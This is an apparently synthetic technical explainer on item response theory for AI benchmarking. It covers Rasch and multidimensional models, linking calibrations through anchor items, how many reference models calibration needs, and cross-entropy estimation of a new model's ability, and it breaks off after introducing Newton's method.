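# Predicting a new AI model's capabilities from a few anchor results on a shared item scale

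## The question and the statistical model behind it

Developers and evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task is called an item and is scored separately, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The benchmark score is the average over all items. Benchmarks can be very large. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 14,000 items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 estimate that running a single language model once through HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, takes more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors, or costs over $10,000 in fees for a commercial model. Developers repeat such runs many times, at successive stages of training and with different prompts.

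Suppose a new model has answered a few dozen items, and we want to predict how it would do on thousands of others. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of mental testing, offers a way to do this. Other AI models, called reference models, have already attempted all the items, and their results show how hard each item is. Once these difficulties are known, a few answers are enough to estimate the new model's ability, which gives its chance of success on every item it has not attempted.

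The raw score on the few dozen items is a poor measure of a model's capabilities. If two models each solve 30 of 50 items, but the first was given easy items and the second hard ones, both score 60% even though the second is stronger. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that such mismatches are hard to avoid when hospitals test models on their own patient data, which they cannot share, or when security testers make their attacks harder or easier as they go. Drawing items at random from one benchmark removes the bias, because each model then gets roughly the usual mix of easy and hard items. But a score of 60% on 50 random items still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and by itself it doesn't predict how the model will do on a harder benchmark or on any particular item.

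### The response matrix

The raw material is a table with one row per AI model and one column per item, known as the response matrix. A small invented example, with three reference models and one new model:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
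| New model | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |

The task is to replace the question marks with probabilities. Real matrices vary widely in shape. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science* by Truong and Koyejo (2025), lists a matrix of 134 rows by 500 columns for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and one of 48 by 12,257 for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Some cells are empty, and the gaps are seldom random. In the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time, 11% of the cells are empty because older models attempted only the earlier problems.

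On tasks that require tools, such as repairing software, a row usually represents an AI model together with its scaffold, the program that lets the model run commands and recover from errors. The ability estimated from such a row therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

### Item response models

An item response model is a formula for the probability that a given AI model solves a given item. It describes the AI model by an ability, θ, and the item by one or more item parameters. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each item only a difficulty, b:

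P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is σ(0) = 50%, so b is the ability at which a model has even odds on the item. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0, 50% on one with b = 1, and 12% on one with b = 3.

The formula assigns different abilities to the two models that both scored 60%, the first on easy items and the second on hard ones. If all the easy items have b = −1 and all the hard ones b = 1, each model's ability is 0.41 above the difficulty of its items, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. That puts the first model at θ = −0.59 and the second at θ = 1.41. On items of difficulty 0, the formula predicts scores of 36% for the first model and 80% for the second. On items of difficulty 2, it predicts 7% and 36%.

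Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of success on any item by e, about 2.7, so an item's difficulty cancels out when two AI models are compared on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that this makes it possible to compare AI models that attempted different items, provided the Rasch model fits the data. The chapter also shows that if the Rasch model holds and every AI model attempts the same items, the raw score is enough to estimate θ, because knowing which items a model got right adds no information about θ beyond the number correct.

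Truong and colleagues tested the Rasch model on 22 datasets and 172 language models. For a randomly chosen language model, they took 50 answers, estimated θ, and predicted the answers to 50 other items. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that an item the language model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than an item it failed. The Rasch predictions averaged 0.78, against 0.50 for predictions from the raw score. A raw score always gets 0.50 on this test because it assigns the same chance to every unseen item and so cannot rank them. The gap therefore shows the value of knowing the item difficulties, but it is weak evidence of how accurately 50 answers estimate θ.

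A second experiment tests the easy-and-hard problem more directly. Truong and colleagues left one model out of the calibration, the step that fits the item parameters to the reference models' answers, and then scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard 100-item subsets of each dataset. The Rasch estimates were spread around the ability found on the full dataset, while the subset averages were often far from it.

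The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Take two items with the same difficulty, b = 1, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. A model with θ = 0 has a 12% chance of answering the first correctly and a 38% chance on the second. For a model with θ = 2, the chances are 88% and 62%. The steeper item, with a = 2, separates the two models much more sharply, so an answer to it is better evidence about any model whose ability is near 1. A three-parameter version, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), adds a floor c for lucky guesses, which is about 0.25 on a question with four options.

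More parameters do not guarantee better predictions. In tests by Truong and colleagues, neither the two- nor the three-parameter model beat the Rasch model. They think this is probably because they had too few AI models to fit the extra parameters well. Human testing has far more respondents. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) reports that three-parameter fits for the SAT, the American college admissions test, typically used samples of 2,500 to 3,000 people per item.

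All these versions share a stronger restriction. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes of the one- and two-parameter forms, a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance on every single item. A model that is better than its rival at mathematics and worse at programming does not fit. The multidimensional model makes room for it by turning ability into a list of numbers, with a matching list of discriminations for each item:

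P = σ(a·θ + d) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Here d sets how easy the item is overall. With a single dimension, d equals −ab, which gives back the two-parameter formula. Suppose one model has θ = (1.5, −0.5), another has θ = (−0.5, 1.5), and two items both have d = −0.5. The first item draws mainly on the first ability, with a = (1.2, 0.2). For the first model the sum is 1.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance. For the second model it is −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, which gives 31%. The second item has a = (0.2, 1.2), so the two percentages are swapped. Calling the two abilities "mathematics" and "programming" would be an interpretation, because the fitting procedure does not name them.

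Extra dimensions improved predictions modestly in one study. When Truong and colleagues gave each model a single ability for all 22 datasets, the AUC on held-out answers was 0.83. Giving each model a separate ability for each dataset raised it to 0.87.

Every version also assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is fixed, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. The probabilities for separate items can therefore be multiplied. For example, the chance that a model with θ = 1 solves the items with b = 0 and b = 1 and fails the one with b = 3 is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88, or 32%. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption. A model that misreads the passage may fail all of its items together, so ten such items provide less evidence about θ than ten unrelated ones.

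### Origins

The idea of putting test questions on a common scale is about a century old. In 1925 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone placed the questions of the Binet–Simon intelligence test on one continuous scale of ability and found them bunched in some ranges and scarce in others, as Moses (2025) recounts in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out a general framework in 1968, and Allan Birnbaum's two- and three-parameter logistic models date from the same year, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Item Response Theory*. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied item response theory to a neural network that judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To their knowledge, this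 was the theory's first use in language processing.

Lalor and colleagues calibrated their items on about 1,000 online workers for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, one harder than the other, and then used the fitted parameters to score the network. On contradictions, the network's accuracy fell from 88% on the easier pairs to 79% on the harder ones, while its estimated θ rose from 1.5 to 1.8. On neutral pairs, accuracy fell from 88% to 83% and θ stayed at about 0.4. Its accuracy was highest on the easier implications, at 96.5%, but its θ there was slightly below the average worker's because nearly everybody solved those items. The steadiness of θ across the two sets is encouraging, but the sets were calibrated separately, so the comparison also requires the two groups of workers to have been about equally able.

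A thousand people cannot label every item of a modern benchmark, so Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, replaced them with 1,000 small neural networks per task, trained on varying amounts of data with varying numbers of wrong labels. The difficulties estimated from these networks agreed only moderately with those estimated from people, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.50 depending on the task and the kind of network. By comparison, the correlation between two halves of the human data was 0.99. Difficulty therefore depends on both the item and the population of respondents, so the choice of reference models matters.

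### Two meanings of "anchor"

In psychometrics, anchor items are items that two tests have in common. When different groups of people take different versions of an exam, a difference in average score could come from the people or from the questions. The shared items make it possible to separate the two, and in item response theory they are used to put the parameters of both versions on one scale. Cook and Eignor advise that the anchor should resemble the full test in content and difficulty and be at least a fifth as long. The same method works for AI benchmarks. The 2026 paper *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares translated versions of benchmarks, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank shifted least between languages.

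In machine learning, "anchor" has a different meaning. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Anchor Points* that, across many models, confidence in the right answer to one item often rises and falls with confidence in the right answer to another. They group such items and use one from each group, the anchor point, to represent the rest. In one example, they ran the language model Falcon-7B on 30 of the 872 items in a sentiment classification test and used the results to predict its answers to the other 842. The predictions matched its answers for 92% of those items. The technique needs no θ or common scale, but it depends on the correlations found among earlier models holding for the new one, and Vivek and colleagues report that they sometimes do not.

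Predicting a new model's capabilities from a few results requires anchors in both senses. The anchor set has to represent the items it stands in for, and its known parameters have to place the new model on the existing scale. Maia Polo and colleagues choose anchors by grouping items with similar fitted parameters, then estimate the new model's θ while holding those parameters fixed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also uses one anchor set for both purposes, as a fixed test and as the scale to which evaluators can later attach new items.

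### The inference and its five assumptions

The new model's answers to the anchor set give an estimate of its ability, θ. The reference models' answers have already given estimates of the parameters of every other item. The formula uses both to calculate a probability for each item the new model has not attempted, and the average of these probabilities is its predicted score. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that an ability estimate does not necessarily mean the same thing in different populations. The method depends on five assumptions, each of which could be false and is tested separately below.

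1. The items share one scale. The scale of ability has no natural zero or unit, so difficulties from two unconnected calibrations are not comparable. If the zero points differ by one unit, a predicted 50% on a Rasch item should have been 73% or 27%.

2. The anchors pin down θ. Ten Rasch items with b = 4 would hardly distinguish a model with θ = 0 from one with θ = 1, since the first has an 83% chance of failing all ten and the second 62%.

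3. The same θ governs the tasks to be predicted. An ability estimated from mathematics questions supports a forecast about programming only so far as both depend on the same underlying quantity.

4. The new model lies within the range the scale covers. Beyond that range there may be too few items near the model's own level to locate its ability. An item that every reference model failed is a further problem, because the data put no upper limit on its difficulty.

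5. The items work for the new model as they did for the reference models. If the new model met some of the anchor questions during training, those questions are easier for it than their parameters imply, and its estimated ability comes out too high.

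## Putting items and models on one scale

The first of the five assumptions is that all items share one scale. Fitting an item response model does not ensure this, because the answers alone do not determine the scale's zero point or unit size.

### Why the scale is arbitrary

Under the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on an item with b = 0. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the model has θ = 6 and the item has b = 5. The difference is still 1 and the chance is still 73%, so we can't tell the two scales apart from the answers, however many we collect.

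The two-parameter model leaves the unit open as well. Take the same model and item, with a = 1. If we double every θ and every b and halve every a, the formula gives 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1, which is again 73%. In general, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* sets out, every probability stays the same when we choose any number m and any positive number s and replace the parameters by

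θ* = (θ − m) / s, b* = (b − m) / s, a* = s·a

Whoever fits the statistical model therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. A common convention gives the reference models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but two teams that follow it with different reference models still get different scales. Suppose one team calibrates a benchmark on the models of 2024, and another calibrates a different benchmark on the much stronger models of 2026. The average model has θ = 0 in both calibrations, so comparing θ values across them hides two years of progress.

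In a two-dimensional model, if we swap the two numbers in every ability vector and in every item's list of discriminations, the sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ does not change. Rotating the abilities and discriminations together also leaves it unchanged. Two separate multidimensional calibrations can therefore differ in the direction of their axes as well as in their zero and unit.

### Joining calibrations through shared items

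Two calibrations can be compared once they have something in common, usually a set of items. In joint (or concurrent) calibration, the evaluator puts all the answers into a single response matrix, leaves a cell empty wherever a model did not attempt an item, and fits everything at once. When some models attempted harder items than others, the empty cells distort simple averages, as Kang argues in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), but that alone does not bias the joint fit. Joint calibration requires overlap, however. If one group of models attempted only benchmark X and another group only benchmark Y, we could add 3 to every ability and difficulty on Y without changing any probability. Each new benchmark also requires a new fit, which changes all the old estimates, including any already published.

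The alternative is to calibrate each dataset separately and then convert one scale into the other. In the Rasch model, this means adding a constant. Suppose the same anchors have an average difficulty of 0.4 on scale A and −0.2 on scale B. The items are identical, so the gap of 0.6 must come from the choice of zero, and we add 0.6 to every ability and difficulty on scale B. A model with θ = 0.5 moves to 1.1, and an item with b = 1.3 moves to 1.9. The model's chance of answering that item correctly is 31% before and after. If we converted only the model's ability and compared 1.1 with the item's original difficulty of 1.3, we would predict 45%.

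The two-parameter model also needs a factor for the unit. The simplest method, mean-sigma linking, takes it from the spread of the anchors' difficulties. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2 on scale A and 0.8 on scale B, one unit on B corresponds to 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 units on A. With the averages from before, the conversion is

b on A = 1.5 × (b on B) + 0.7

where 0.7 is what it takes to move the anchors' average from −0.2 to 0.4. Abilities follow the same rule, and discriminations are divided by 1.5. An item with a = 1.8 and b = 1 on scale B becomes one with a = 1.2 and b = 2.2, and a model with θ = 0 moves to 0.7. Its chance of success is 14% on either scale.

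*The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) compared mean-sigma linking with four other methods. Two of these calculate the scaling factor from the anchors' average discriminations. The other two choose the conversion that best matches the anchors' curves, which plot the chance of success against ability, either item by item or for the anchors as a whole. The study simulated three linked tests of 20 to 80 items, taken by groups of 25 to 1,000 people. The root-mean-square error in ability was 23 units with mean-sigma linking and 1.2 with item-by-item curve matching. Most of the difference probably comes from the smallest groups, where one very inaccurate difficulty estimate can distort the standard deviation. Weber and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters little, which is a fair reading of the correlations between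 true and estimated abilities (0.80 to 0.88). However, stretching or shifting a scale changes the predicted probabilities without changing these correlations.

We can also join scales in a chain. If tests 1 and 3 have no items in common but each shares some with test 2, we convert from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3. In the Rasch model the shifts add up, and so do their errors. If each shift has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, the total shift after ten links has a standard error of 0.32.

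Fixed-parameter calibration avoids the conversion. The evaluator tests some models on both the old anchors and the new items, then fits the new items' parameters while holding the anchors' parameters constant. Suppose the anchors put four reference models at θ = −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two of the four solve a new Rasch item. The best estimate of the item's difficulty on the old scale is the value of b at which we would expect two successes. That value is 0.5, where the models' chances of success are 18%, 38%, 62% and 82%. In practice, the software estimates the abilities and the new difficulties together, and only the anchors' parameters stay fixed. Old abilities keep their values, and in a multidimensional model the anchors also keep the axes fixed. However, any error in the anchors' parameters becomes permanent.

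### Joining calibrations through shared models

When two benchmarks have no items in common, models that have attempted both can link their scales. The arithmetic is the same as for shared items, but uses the models' abilities instead of the items' difficulties. If the shared models' abilities average 0.5 on one scale and 0.1 on the other, the scales' zero points differ by 0.4.

Linking sets of items through respondents who answer all of them is rarely practical with people, who get tired, but language models can answer any number of questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, with results for more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. Fitting a three-parameter item response model to a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they split each benchmark's items into subsets of at least 100, calibrated each subset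 separately and joined them by mean-sigma linking. Every language model had answered every item, so all of them served as links.

Models that appear in two datasets can reliably link them only if their ability is the same in both. That condition apparently failed in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, which combines MMLU results from HELM with results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available models. Only 22 of the 6,544 models appear in both sources. With the item parameters held fixed, these 22 models' ability estimates tended to be higher when based on the HELM data. Much of the gap seems to come from scoring. HELM recorded whether each answer was right, while the leaderboard data gave the probability the model assigned to the right option. A model that assigns 60% to the right option scores 1 under HELM's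 rule and 0.6 under the leaderboard's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects, so no single correction would remove them.

### Growing a benchmark suite by fixed-parameter calibration

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed-parameter calibration to a growing suite of AI benchmarks, so that evaluators can add datasets without rerunning models they have already tested. The procedure has four steps.

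1. Fit a multidimensional two-parameter model to the first dataset, using the answers of the reference models.
2. Group the items by their fitted parameters and keep the most representative item of each group as an anchor. From then on, the anchors' parameters do not change.
3. When a new dataset arrives, fit its items while holding the parameters of all earlier anchors constant. Then choose anchors from the new dataset in the same way.
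4. Give a new model all the anchors collected so far, find the θ that makes its answers most probable, and use that θ to predict its accuracy on the full datasets.

Habba and colleagues tested the procedure on existing results from two suites. The first has 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six datasets: MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The second has 428 models and treats the 57 subjects of MMLU as separate datasets. In each suite they added datasets one at a time in random order. After each addition they predicted the test models' accuracy on the newest dataset and compared the predictions with the models' actual accuracy on all its items.

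With 100 anchors per dataset, the mean absolute error was 2 to 3 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its plain average on 100 random items will be off by about 3.7 points on average. The gain over random sampling was therefore moderate with 100 anchors, and it was larger with fewer. The anchors included items from the newest dataset, so the experiment shows how well 100 items represent the rest of their own dataset, with some help from the other datasets. It does not show that a model's results on old datasets predict its accuracy on a new one.

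The rank correlations between predicted and true accuracy, where 1 means an identical ranking of the models, were as follows:

| Suite and anchors per dataset | Random sample | Joint calibration | Fixed-parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Leaderboard, 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard, 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects, 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
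| MMLU subjects, 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects, 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU subjects, 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Holding the old parameters fixed works almost as well as refitting everything. It clearly beats random sampling on the leaderboard suite with 25 anchors and on MMLU with 10, but random sampling ranked the models slightly better on the MMLU subjects with 25 or 50 anchors. The last row is a weak test because some subjects, such as abstract algebra, have only 100 questions, and the anchors cover all of them. Using 100 anchors for each of the 57 subjects would be about 40% of MMLU, while 100 anchors are 1% of the items in HellaSwag.

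Habba and colleagues found that the error stayed low and stable along the chain in both suites, although we would expect chained conversions to accumulate error as datasets are added. A likely reason is that each prediction uses fresh anchors from the dataset in question, so slightly misplacing older datasets does little harm. The leaderboard chain is also short, with at most five datasets added after the first. Because the order was random and the models came from one pool, the chain did not reproduce how models and benchmarks change together over several years.

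Adding a dataset takes a constant amount of computation, whereas joint calibration has to reprocess all the accumulated anchors each time. The number of questions a new model must answer still grows with the suite, reaching 600 for six datasets at 100 anchors each.

In one of two further experiments, Habba and colleagues replaced the representative anchors with the items of highest discrimination and left everything else unchanged. The prediction error rose substantially in both suites. The most discriminating items fall in a narrow region of the scale, while the representative anchors, chosen by grouping items, cover the whole range of difficulty and discrimination.

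The other experiment varied the number of reference models. On the leaderboard suite, calibration with 25 models gave unstable errors, and the predictions became reliable at roughly 100. On the MMLU subjects, 25 models were enough. Habba and colleagues conclude that the method needs at least dozens of reference models. MMLU may have needed fewer because its subjects share a format and probably draw on more similar abilities than the leaderboard's six datasets, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

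### How many reference models calibration needs

A hundred reference models would be a small sample in human testing. Weber and colleagues cite the usual advice of 500 test takers for a two-parameter model and 1,000 for a three-parameter model. In their simulations, the correlation between true and estimated difficulties averaged 0.42 with 25 test takers, 0.82 with 100 and 0.97 with 500. Discriminations were much harder to estimate. Their correlations were 0.20, 0.47 and 0.73 at the same sample sizes, and only 0.79 with 1,000 test takers.

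The example with four reference models shows how much one model's result can change an estimate from a small sample. Two successes put the new item's difficulty at 0.5. If one more model had solved it, the estimate would have been −0.9. In simulations for *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in that model's answers but does not add a new model to the sample.

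Near-copies of a model do not add much either. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrates all 14,042 MMLU questions on 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. When it splits the models at random into two groups of 500 and calibrates each group separately, the two sets of difficulties correlate at 0.992. However, the 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, and these come from just 50 combinations of model family and size, so a random split puts close relatives into both groups. The high correlation shows that the difficulties are precise for this population, but not that they would be the same for a model family outside it.

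The reference models also need to differ enough in ability. If all of them solve an item, we learn only that it is easy for them. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes this problem for language models that imitate students. When they are too alike, the difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy items, and span a narrower range.

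*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses simple checks on the response matrix, which need no fitting, to decide whether a Rasch model is suitable. One check compares every pair of models on each item and measures how often the stronger model does worse than the weaker one. Another compares every pair of items for each model and measures how often the model has a lower solve rate on the easier item than on the harder one. A matrix passes only if both rates are at most 30% and there is enough variation among models and among items.

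In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these difficulties systematically. AI benchmarks typically have fewer test takers and far more items than human tests, and the models' abilities often fall into clusters instead of following a bell curve, for example when a leaderboard includes dozens of variants of one popular model. Jiang and colleagues simulated response matrices using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They covered 18,000 conditions, with three item response models and four estimation tools.

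Marginal maximum likelihood, a standard tool in human testing, fits the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of plausible parameter values, which is slow. Variational inference is faster because it approximates the plausible values with a simpler distribution. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) proposed it for item response models because the most accurate Bayesian methods were too slow, while faster methods such as marginal maximum likelihood were less accurate and captured uncertainty poorly. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a fourth tool for evaluating language models, the pseudo-Siamese network, which pairs one neural network for the models with another for the items.

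None of the four works well in every setting. Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that do scale could give unreliable rankings and item characteristics when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator with thousands of items and a few dozen models may therefore get unreliable results from the tools that can handle that many items.

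Habba and colleagues obtained good results from about 100 reference models, but they were predicting average accuracy, which is easier to get right than the parameters of individual items. Suppose calibration overestimates the difficulty of some items by 0.5 and underestimates the rest by 0.5. On an item where the model has even odds, the predicted chance of success will be off by about 12 percentage points. Averaged over 1,000 items, independent errors of this size nearly cancel, leaving an error of well under one point. A calibration can therefore be accurate enough to predict a benchmark score but not to predict which items the new model will fail.

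The same distinction explains why a statistical model can predict well even when its parameters mean little. Li and colleagues checked the calibration used by Maia Polo and colleagues, which fits up to 15 dimensions of ability to 395 models, and found that it failed a standard test of fit on all five benchmarks they examined. They attribute the failure to fitting too many dimensions with too few models. I would not interpret any single discrimination parameter from such a fit, or any label given to one of its dimensions.

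When few models are available, using the probability each one gives to every option on a multiple-choice question can partly make up for the shortage. Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards most of this information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a model that uses all the options to data from 189 language models and 31,554 questions. They then calibrated on smaller and smaller random samples of the language models and predicted the answers of those left out. Item response models that use only right and wrong became unstable with few language models, while the option-level model gave useful item parameters with as few as five. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found a similar benefit in simulations. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved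 the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The approach has limited use, though, because Fei and colleagues had to switch off step-by-step reasoning to get comparable probabilities, and tasks such as software repair have no answer options.

Extra item parameters can improve accuracy when there are enough AI models. Using the full set of 189 AI models, Fei and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out answers was 80.9% for the Rasch model, 81.6% for the two-parameter model and 82.3% for the three-parameter model. Truong and colleagues had found no such gain with 172 AI models, so the number of AI models cannot fully explain their result.

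### Calibration errors that the standard error omits

Once an evaluator fixes the anchors' parameters, the software treats them as exact. Suppose a new model answers 50 Rasch anchors whose difficulties are close to its ability. The usual standard error of θ is 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success on each anchor. Here p is about 0.5 for every anchor, so the standard error is about 1 / √(50 × 0.25), or 0.28. This covers only the chance variation in which of the 50 items the model solves. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* calls such figures "fixed-item SEs" and notes that they omit uncertainty in the item parameters.

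How much this matters depends on whether the anchors' errors are independent. With 100 reference models, each difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.2. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel over 50 anchors and add about 0.03 to the uncertainty of θ, which is negligible next to 0.28.

Adding more anchors does not cancel an error they all share. If a faulty link has placed all the anchors 0.3 too low, the new model's θ also comes out 0.3 too low. With 500 anchors, the reported standard error shrinks to 0.09, and the usual 95% interval of ±0.18 will probably miss the true value.

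The effect on the predictions depends on which items are being predicted. If their difficulties are also 0.3 too low, the two errors cancel, because the prediction depends only on θ − b. If they come from another benchmark without this error, the model's predicted chance of success will be 43% instead of 50% on an item it actually has an even chance of answering correctly. Every later model that answers the same anchors gets the same error, so the models' ranking hardly changes, and a high rank correlation is no evidence that the predicted scores are right.

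Errors in estimated discrimination affect the standard error itself. If the true discrimination of the 50 anchors is 1 but calibration estimates it at 1.5, the calculated standard error is 0.19 instead of 0.28. Picking the items with the highest estimated discrimination makes this mistake more likely, because some rank high only by chance in the calibration sample.

An evaluator can estimate the missing uncertainty by resampling the reference models, recalibrating on each sample and recording how much the new model's θ varies. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, where the models were independent, 200 such samples gave standard errors close to the true variation. Real reference models are often related, so resampling whole families is safer than resampling single models.

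## Estimating a new model's ability by minimising cross-entropy

With the anchors' parameters fixed, the only unknown is the new model's ability, θ. The simplest estimate is the value of θ that makes the model's observed answers most probable. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) presents a method for testing language models on fewer questions. It also holds the item parameters fixed, but it combines the answers with a prior assumption about which abilities are plausible, a refinement explained below.

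Take five Rasch anchors with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The new model solves the three easiest and fails the two hardest.

### The loss function

If θ were 0, the chances of success on the five anchors would be 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%. Under local independence, the probability of three successes followed by two failures would be 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.88, or 21%. If θ were 2, that probability would be 11%. It is highest, at 24%, when θ is 0.59, so 0.59 is the maximum likelihood estimate.

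A product of several thousand probabilities can be too small for a computer to store, so software adds logarithms instead. With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the logarithm of the probability of one answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Adding these terms over the anchors and reversing the sign gives the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ[y log p(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(θ))]

The loss is smallest at the θ that makes the answers most probable, so minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. In the example, the loss is 1.57 at θ = 0, 1.43 at θ = 0.59, 1.50 at θ = 1 and 2.20 at θ = 2. Dividing the loss by the number of anchors gives the cross-entropy, which has its minimum at the same θ. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about different cultures, points out that this is the binary cross-entropy loss already built into machine-learning software.

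### The condition at the minimum

The loss is easier to differentiate in another form. If η stands for a(θ − b), then p = σ(η), and a little algebra turns the loss into

L = Σ[log(1 + e^η) − yη]

The slope of log(1 + e^η) with respect to η is p, and η rises by a for every unit of θ. The slope of the loss is therefore Σa(p − y), and at the minimum

Σa(y − p) = 0

In the Rasch model every a is 1, so cross-entropy is lowest when the expected number of successes equals the actual number. At θ = 0.59 the five chances of success are 93%, 83%, 64%, 40% and 20%, which add up to 3.

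Any other set of three successes gives the same estimate. A model that fails the two easiest anchors and solves the three hardest also gets θ = 0.59, although that pattern is about 400 times less probable and its loss is 7.43 instead of 1.43. An unusually high loss is a reason to suspect that the anchors do not work for the new model as they did for the reference models.

In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate θ depends on which items the new model solved, not just how many. Suppose the anchor with b = 1 has a = 2 and the others keep a = 1. A new model that solves the three easiest anchors has Σay = 3, which gives θ = 0.44. One that solves the anchors at −2, −1 and 1 has Σay = 4, which gives θ = 1.11. Both solved three of five, but their predicted chances of solving a new item with b = 1.5 and a = 1 are 26% and 40%.

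A success counts for more when the item has higher discrimination a, regardless of its difficulty b. When two models attempt the same anchors, solving an anchor at b = 2 counts the same as solving one at b = −2 if both anchors have a = 1. Difficulty affects the estimate through the success probability p, which determines how many successes to expect at each θ.

Real data show the effect of this weighting. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* plots θ against the average probability of the right answer on MMLU's questions about high school government and politics. The language models fall into several curved bands, one mostly of models derived from Mistral, so models with the same average can have different values of θ. Weighting the average by discrimination nearly merges the bands. As the paper notes, this merging follows from the condition above and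 does not show that the families behave alike.

### Finding the minimum

Differentiating the slope once more gives the curvature of the loss:

Σa²p(1 − p)

Every term is positive if a is not zero, so the slope always rises with θ and can cross zero only once. The loss is therefore convex in θ, and any sound method reaches the same minimum from any starting point. This holds only while the item parameters are fixed. During calibration, both a and θ are unknown, and their product makes the loss non-convex, so an algorithm can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest.

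The three-parameter model, which Li and colleagues used, does not have the guarantee either. Its floor c allows for a weak AI model solving a hard item by guessing. If an AI model fails several easy items and solves several hard ones, the loss can have one minimum at a low θ, which treats the successes as lucky guesses, and another at a high θ, which treats the failures as slips. Trying several starting points, or calculating the loss over a grid of θ values, guards against choosing the wrong minimum.

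Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move:

new θ = θ + Σa(y − p) / Σa²p(1 − p)

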